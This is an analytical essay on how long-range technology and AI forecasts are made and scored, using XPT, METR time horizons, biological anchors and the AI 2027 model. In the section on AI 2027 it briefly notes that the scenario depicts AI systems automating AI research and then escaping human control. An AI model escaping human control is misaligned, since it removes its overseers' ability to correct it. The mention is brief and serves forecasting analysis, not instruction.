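A forecaster who extends a trend also needs to know how far wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out and tested it on 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The forecaster estimates the average from $m$ past yearly changes and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast's error is

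$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, one for each year. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the trend, which has a variance of $K^2/m$. An error in the yearly rate adds up over $\tau$ years, so the variance of the accumulated error grows with the square of $\tau$. Once the forecast is longer than the record behind it, the trend error contributes more to the variance than the future shocks do.

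Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels. In round numbers, suppose the logarithm of the panels' price has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with typical shocks of 0.15, over a 33-year record. The ten-year forecast is 37% of today's price, with a typical error of a factor of 1.7, which gives a range from 21% to 63%. The twenty-year forecast is 14%, with a typical error of a factor of 2.3. With only a five-year record, the typical error at twenty years would be a factor of 4.5.

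Farmer and Lafond also allowed one year's shock to carry over into the next, as it might when a shortage lasts. If 60% of each shock carries over, the typical error in a ten-year forecast rises from a factor of 1.7 to 2.1, and in a twenty-year forecast from 2.3 to 3.2.

Suppose a forecaster lowers a ten-year price forecast by 10% because of a new subsidy. That change is about a fifth of the forecast's typical error if the shocks are independent, and a smaller share if they persist. Even if the adjustment is correct, the actual price ten years later will provide almost no evidence for it.

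Economists have found that simple models can also give reasonable ranges over long periods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six models on ten economic variables from many countries. Some of the simplest gave reasonably well-calibrated forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, including a random walk for variables that tend to drift.

### Which studies test adjustment

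None of these studies scores a long-run technology forecast before and after someone adjusted it. Fye et al. and Mullins compare forecasting methods that were used on different questions. Albright, like Kott and Perconti, grades finished forecasts without comparing them with a simpler method. Meng et al. compare experts and models on the same technologies, but the experts made their own predictions rather than revising the models' numbers.

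Tetlock and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of repeated adjustment, because they scored a base rate and people's judgments on the same questions. Their result is good evidence that knowledgeable people can improve on a base rate over 25 years in some fields, but it doesn't show how many adjustments those people made or whether they started from a base rate.

The direct comparisons of forecasts before and after adjustment come from shorter-term forecasting. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which accuracy fell when experts revised statistical forecasts. The sales records that Fildes and Goodwin collected also include both versions of each forecast, but those forecasts extend no more than a month ahead.

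## Scoring the short-run parts of a long-run forecast

Forecasters can't tell until 2050 whether adjusting a forecast for that year improved it, but a view about 2050 usually implies something about the next few years. They can turn those implications into precise questions, give each one a probability and score the probabilities as the questions close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this for AGI, using questions that close within six to 24 months, because nobody can check directly whether forecasters are calibrated on AGI.

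Suppose Ana gives a new kind of battery a 70% chance of powering most cars by 2050, and Ben gives it 20%. They also forecast whether a factory will be selling the battery by 2028, and Ana says 60% while Ben says 30%. A yes would favor Ana's view over Ben's by 2 to 1, and a no would favor Ben's by 7 to 4. Had both said 60%, the answer would still count toward their track records, but they would learn nothing from it about who is right about 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback and the lack of good short-run proxies among the obstacles to forecasting such distant outcomes.

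### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast better. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022.

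Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had come due by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

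AI was the great exception to slow change. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
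| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology, which may be part of why the two groups had similar overall accuracy.

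### Why the AI forecasts were too low

The forecasters may have started from a reasonable base rate and adjusted too little for what was special about AI, or they may have started from a base rate of little change when they could have extended a trend. The tournament's forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs favor the second explanation. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares these forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

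| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Efficiency gained from better algorithms | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–347% |

Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, while 34% a year multiplies it by about 10. Epoch AI's range is also an estimate, but even its lowest figure for spending is above the experts' highest.

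The participants explained their low spending forecasts by writing that major companies were cutting costs, that cheaper computing would offset the growth of models, and that a shortage of training text would keep models small. These reasons are plausible but speculative, and they all lower the forecast. The forecasts therefore look like the result of several downward adjustments to a fast trend, or of a starting point that ignored the trend, rather than a failure to adjust.

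The case is less clear for the benchmarks. Developers had published scores on MATH and MMLU for only a couple of years, and a trend fitted to such a short record has a large error. But the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had been collecting forecasts for MATH and other benchmarks since 2021, and both AI experts and superforecasters had guessed far too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by the second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress even after seeing the earlier results, which means they were adjusting too little.

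The olympiad had no comparable series of past scores to extend, so a forecaster in 2022 had to start from zero gold medals and decide how far to adjust. A forecast of 2.3% was a small adjustment, and we can't tell from one event whether it was too small or just unlucky.

A general rule to expect more change would have improved the tournament's AI forecasts but made its hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts worse.

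### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute hoped that short-run scores would show whose long-run judgments to trust, but so far they have not. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, including AI catastrophe, were all close to zero.

With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the result rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill only roughly, which makes any real link look weaker than it is.

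A further reason is that people with opposite views of the long run often agreed about the short run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports significantly more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. Where the groups did differ, the results favor the experts' view of AI progress, because the experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but most of these results came from better language models, so they overlap heavily and the true combined ratio could be not much above 3.7. This is evidence about how fast AI improves, which is only one part of an argument about danger.

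The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favor the experts' view by 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters' view by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected it. Questions about unlikely events usually resolve to no, which provides almost no evidence for either view.

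### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

The XPT's forecasters were mostly cautious about AI, while a survey run by the website AI Digest drew people who leaned the other way. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year, and half of them expected machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI and the organizers scored the results.

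| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
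| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

A no-change forecast would have failed badly on every benchmark. Across the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have.

The Cybench forecast was the least accurate among the benchmarks, and Epoch AI's reading of the participants' written reasons suggests two explanations. Some participants judged the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because hacking ability would bring unwelcome scrutiny. This second idea was a speculative adjustment that made sense given companies' incentives but moved the forecast the wrong way.

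FrontierMath comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement the median forecast was around 30% too low, and afterwards it was around 10% too high. The news made the forecasts more accurate, although people overreacted slightly. Different people answered before and after, so some of the shift may come from differences between the two groups.

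Epoch AI's review describes a forecast that was further off. About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so its author thought a system that could do most of both might reasonably score near 75%, and expected the score to at least clear 50%. In hindsight, the author blamed giving too much weight to o3 and wrongly believing that the difficulty levels marked what AI could and couldn't solve.

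Revenue was the largest miss. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the shortfall on a log scale. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in one year, while many participants were extrapolating growth of two or three times.

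Participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. A high rating required that a model either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to people with basic training. Many participants argued that a novel threat was unlikely, but they appear to have paid too little attention to the second criterion, the one the models met.

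People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected them later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put human-level machines on track for 2030. But someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little about real work can expect the same scores and a much later date. The benchmark questions can't separate those two views, just as the factory question can't separate Ana and Ben when both say 60%.

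### How METR measures time horizons

Most benchmarks run out at 100%. The evaluation group METR measures progress on a scale with no fixed top, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it, has three steps. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, normally six times each. Finally it fits a curve for the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a human time $t$, which can be written as

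$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,\ln\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $h$ is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, and the resulting curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

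A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI agents usually finish them faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the odds on any one task may be much higher or lower. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares the systems with a new hire or freelancer who lacks background on the project. Its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and AI systems do worse on messy ones.

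*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This gave forecasters a trend to extend. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

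### A panel nearly overtaken within weeks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts in regular waves. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the wave began.

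| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and came within 25 minutes of the other two forecasts.

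The panel's year-end numbers closely match the old trend, in which doubling every 210 days turns 1.5 hours into about 3.5 hours by December 31. But a faster trend was already visible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. A 135-day doubling time gives 5.6 hours by the same date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about a METR revision that used longer tasks, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, which gives 7.5 hours. The match with the slow trend could be a coincidence, and one strong model could have arrived early by luck. Still, the panel's error resembles the XPT's, in that both forecasts stayed close to the past trend when recent progress was faster.

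The expert panel's median date for the eight-hour mark was 2030, later than either trend would reach it. Even doubling every 210 days would reach eight hours in September 2027, so a 2030 date would require the trend to slow considerably.

LEAP also asked whether most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it happens. Because the experts' dates assume that it happens before 2100, their forecast implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%),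 rather than the even chance that readers might infer from the median year.

In summer 2025 and again in this wave, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Where the measure stands now

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes a forecast that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made in January 2026 by applying one speculative adjustment to a trend. The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra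 already thought the forecast was much too conservative, which means the adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

The measurement had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. That interval is too wide to show whether a forecast of 20 hours was more accurate than one of 24. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

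On November 20, 2026, METR released a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week-long figure is for a 50% success rate, it is close to the 40 hours that Cotra gave only a 20% chance of exceeding. The tasks have changed since January, so the comparison is rough.

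The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, which affects the time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forecaster would therefore do better to ask how fast the horizon will double than whether it will pass a given number of hours.

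The new tasks also include work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, a year after every model had been clearly below it.

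The gap is even larger in everyday work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that OpenAI and Google had published for their own employees' tasks with METR-style horizons estimated for the same models. At 80% success, the real-work horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to infer those estimates from an index of other benchmark scores, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. A forecaster who uses the time horizon to test a view about when AI will automate research needs to state how much of that gap must close, and by when. Otherwise the question will resolve without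 testing the view.

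## Forecasting when advanced AI arrives

Three well-known forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive start from something measurable and add a series of judgments. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model gave a median date of 2050. In 2023, two forecasters multiplied ten probabilities and got a 0.4% chance of advanced AI by 2043. In April 2025, the model behind the AI 2027 scenario put AI systems that outdo the best human programmers two or three years away. None of these dates has passed, but many of the estimates behind them can already be checked.

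### Biological anchors

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a company could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model compares the computation such a system needs with the computation a company could pay for:

$$P(\text{affordable by year }t)=P\bigl(R\le S_t\times H_t\times A_t\bigr)$$

$R$ is the computation needed to train the system with 2020's methods. $S_t$ is the money a company would spend on one training run, $H_t$ is the computation a dollar buys, and $A_t$ is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the amount needed.

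Researchers can measure past values of the three trends and extend them. Nobody could measure $R$, because nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology. One uses the computation that a human brain does while a person grows up, and another uses the far larger amount that nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the comparisons by judgment, which gave a very wide range for $R$. Combined with her best guesses for the trends, this range gave a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050.

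In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, partly because she corrected her assumptions about hardware. The 2020 version relied on a chip that Nvidia had since replaced with one two to three times as powerful. It used rental prices, although large companies paid two to three times less, and it assumed that training used a third of a chip's capacity when half had become normal. Together these corrections make computation 6 to 13.5 times cheaper than the 2020 version assumed.

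In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar tested how much the result depends on the trends by replacing them with the median forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters while keeping Cotra's range for $R$.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
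| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the computation needed, from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough computation is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Same, by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Hadshar attributes most of the gap to different forecasts of how fast spending would grow and prices would fall. Over ten years, Cotra's rates multiply the computation a company can buy by 256, compared with 12 for the superforecasters' rates. Many superforecasters took the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies would be willing to pay. Some superforecasters also used outdated prices, so they predicted that future computation would cost more than it already did.

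With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organizers asked them directly, their median was 3.75%, which is about 14 times lower in odds. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition, which counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded the previous record by 15%. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI, which the survey defined more loosely. Hadshar also thinks they would have rejected some of Cotra's assumptions, especially the range for $R$.

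Their direct answers were also incoherent. They gave a 3% chance that world output would grow that fast by 2100, lower than the 3.75% they gave for 2070. The 3.75% is therefore a poor standard for judging the model, but it does show how far people will depart from what their own inputs imply when they distrust an argument.

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive training run so far had already passed the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2024. Cotra did better on spending and prices but badly on algorithms. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten later wrote of the model that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%, mostly on the basis of one paper about an image-recognition task. A reader quotes the passage below *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

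Over five years, 200% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 243 and 30% growth multiplies it by 3.7. The 65-fold difference equals about five years of progress at the model's pace. Cotra had written that she spent very little time on this input. It came from measured progress on a narrow task, and the model applied it to very different systems. The weights on the biological anchors were much more speculative, and we still can't say how wrong they were.

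### Ten steps to 2043

The ten-step estimate comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI who has won prizes in several forecasting contests. The paper sets a high bar, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, by 2043 for less than $25 per hour of human labor replaced. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

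| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
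| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the chance of escaping all five kinds of derailment is 38%. Nearly all of these probabilities are judgments. The cost step, which lowers the total more than any other, depends on how much computation a brain does, and estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude.

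Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that a product of ten probabilities will almost always be small. They concluded that they had made neither of the two errors Yudkowsky had named in the multiple-stage fallacy, which are neglecting other routes to the outcome and failing to condition each probability on the earlier steps. They argued that their steps were generic and didn't assume a particular kind of algorithm. They had also imagined a world on its way to AGI, in which companies build chip factories and power plants much faster than today and the risks of war and regulation are higher.

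A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the steps still required success in every area separately, when a large success in one could make up for a shortfall in another. Much better algorithms, for example, would make expensive chips less of a problem. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. For symmetrical quantities, the right answer is 50%, but requiring all five to be above average gives 3%. The critic later withdrew part of the objection because the cost step did allow for algorithms better than the brain's. But that allowance made it unclear what the 60% and 40% in the first two steps meant.

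The critic also disputed the cost step's figure of roughly one to ten million computer operations each time a synapse fires. By that figure, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should have behaved like a brain with about a thousand neurons.

In the same discussion, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said their conditional probabilities counted help from AGI's predecessors, such as narrow AI or a human-level system too expensive for wide use. They did not count help from AGI in building the computers needed to train it, because that would put the effect before the cause. This reasoning is sound for the first AGI, but they were forecasting a cheap AGI that could also do physical work. An expensive AGI could arrive earlier and help to lower the cost and design the robots. The critic thought this could happen through automated research.

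We have learned little about the sociopolitical steps in the three and a half years since June 2023. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development in that time. If the risk of derailment is spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance of avoiding all five derailments rises from 38% to about 45%. Regulation remains the most likely cause of delay, since several well-known researchers now call for a pause.

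The technical steps have moved much further. The best systems now finish software tasks that take a person a week. They run on ordinary data-center chips, which supply a tiny fraction of the computation in the brain estimate, so that estimate can't be a minimum for this kind of work. The current scale of construction makes 46% for chips and power look low. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI infrastructure accounted for most US economic growth at the end of 2025. Robots are further behind. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects them to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by the end of 2027.

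Suppose we give the first two steps 90% each, low enough running costs 70%, capable robots 60%, enough chips and power 80%, and avoiding all five derailments 45%. Multiplying these gives 12%, thirty times the original forecast. But if AI takes over AI research, all the technical steps become more likely together, so a forecast that multiplies probabilities set one at a time will still be too low.

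### The model behind AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI systems could automate AI research and then escape human control. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 covering the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who overlooked the date on the 2021 scenario could have taken it for a garbled but basically reasonable history.

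The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never quite its authors' central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a superforecaster and co-author, says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

A separate model supported the dates by forecasting when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that does the programming in AI research better than the best human engineers. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizon. The other started from the machine-learning test RE-Bench and added the time needed to get from passing it to doing the real job.

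| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its doubling time | METR's measurements |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Judgment |
| Whether each doubling will be faster than the last | Judgment (45% likely, for Lifland) |
| How much AI speeds up AI research along the way | Judgment |
| When AI masters RE-Bench | A curve fitted to scores, then changed by judgment |
| Time to close the gaps between the test and real work | Judgment |

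The question of whether doublings get faster has an outsize effect. Suppose the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and the target is a working year, or about 2,000 hours. At a steady pace that takes 49 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 31 months. The horizon would then become infinite after 45 months, since the doubling times add up to a finite total:

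$$4.5\times(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45$$

Raising the target to ten working years adds 15 months to the forecast if each doubling takes the same time, but only four if each takes less time than the last. A forecaster who assumes that doublings speed up has therefore determined most of the forecast before measuring anything else.

In 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the model's accelerating curve had no empirical support and that its shape was arbitrary. The blogger also said that the authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and then substituted their own date, and that a graph they had circulated didn't represent what the model typically produced. More generally, titotal thought the model had too many parts for the evidence behind it.

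Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded the point about the graph, dropped one of the arguments for acceleration and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He disagreed on the central question because he thought a forecaster should make a best guess about every important factor, even without data, and he strongly favored intuitive adjustments to fitted numbers. He also thought the model was the least bad available.

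Lifland objected to fitted curves for RE-Bench that leveled off at a score of 0.5, because reference solutions already reached 1.0, a fact the curves left out. By the end of 2025, AI systems had scored 1.13. Lifland was therefore right about the ceiling, which partly settles the disagreement.

There were arguments for the accelerating curve but no comparable fact. The revised model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 and a chance of roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027. Lifland estimated that someone very confident that doublings would not speed up by themselves would still get a chance above 10%. The same model structure also gave very different dates depending on who chose the inputs. When forecasters at the company FutureSearch chose them, the median was 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028.

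Another participant in the discussion suspected that the authors had tuned the inputs until the model agreed with their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to, but had probably done so to some extent. Building a model like this can still help expose inconsistent beliefs, but the model's agreement with its authors' views is weak evidence for those views.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates. The main milestone became the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. After news reports about the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) answered in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that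 their views had shifted gradually.

Three months later the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. New measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

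A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to one of three working years takes about 12 doublings. At a steady pace, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by 18 months, and lowering the target to one working year brings it forward by about six more. The first change was based on measurements, but the second was speculative, since no experiment shows what horizon is enough to replace a company's engineers.

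The group recognized that problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and added two other ways to set the date in August. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trusted most, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If uplift is $U_0$ now, the quantity $U-1$ doubles every $d$ months and an Automated Coder requires an uplift of $U^*$, the wait is

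$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated that $U_0=2$, $d=5$ and $U^*=20$, which gives a wait of 21 months. The present value, $U_0$, is uncertain enough to move the date by more than a year and a half, even though it seems the easiest of the three to measure.

| Present uplift | Source of the number | Automated Coder, with the other values fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study | May 2029 |
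| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its study underestimated how much AI helps programmers, because those who expected it to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate it. Their answers for $U$ rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that $U-1$ doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo raised this doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually strong for its date, and then to five, partly out of respect for other forecasters who thought growth was slower. Each correction has a reason, but Kokotajlo set the size of most of them by judgment.

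Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the inputs for all three, so the methods probably share many of his errors and their agreement is little extra evidence. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

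### Grading the scenario

The authors also compare *AI 2027* with events and use its pace as a forecast. If events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, for example, each milestone arrives correspondingly later. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that essentially everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Since the scenario came out in April, about five months of predicted progress had taken about six, which is roughly 83% of the predicted pace.

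In spring 2026, the authors graded their forecast at about 65%. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-center construction. Coding uplift, which matters more for automating research, was at 17% of the predicted level. The authors answered that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the predicted level, had since exceeded the prediction.

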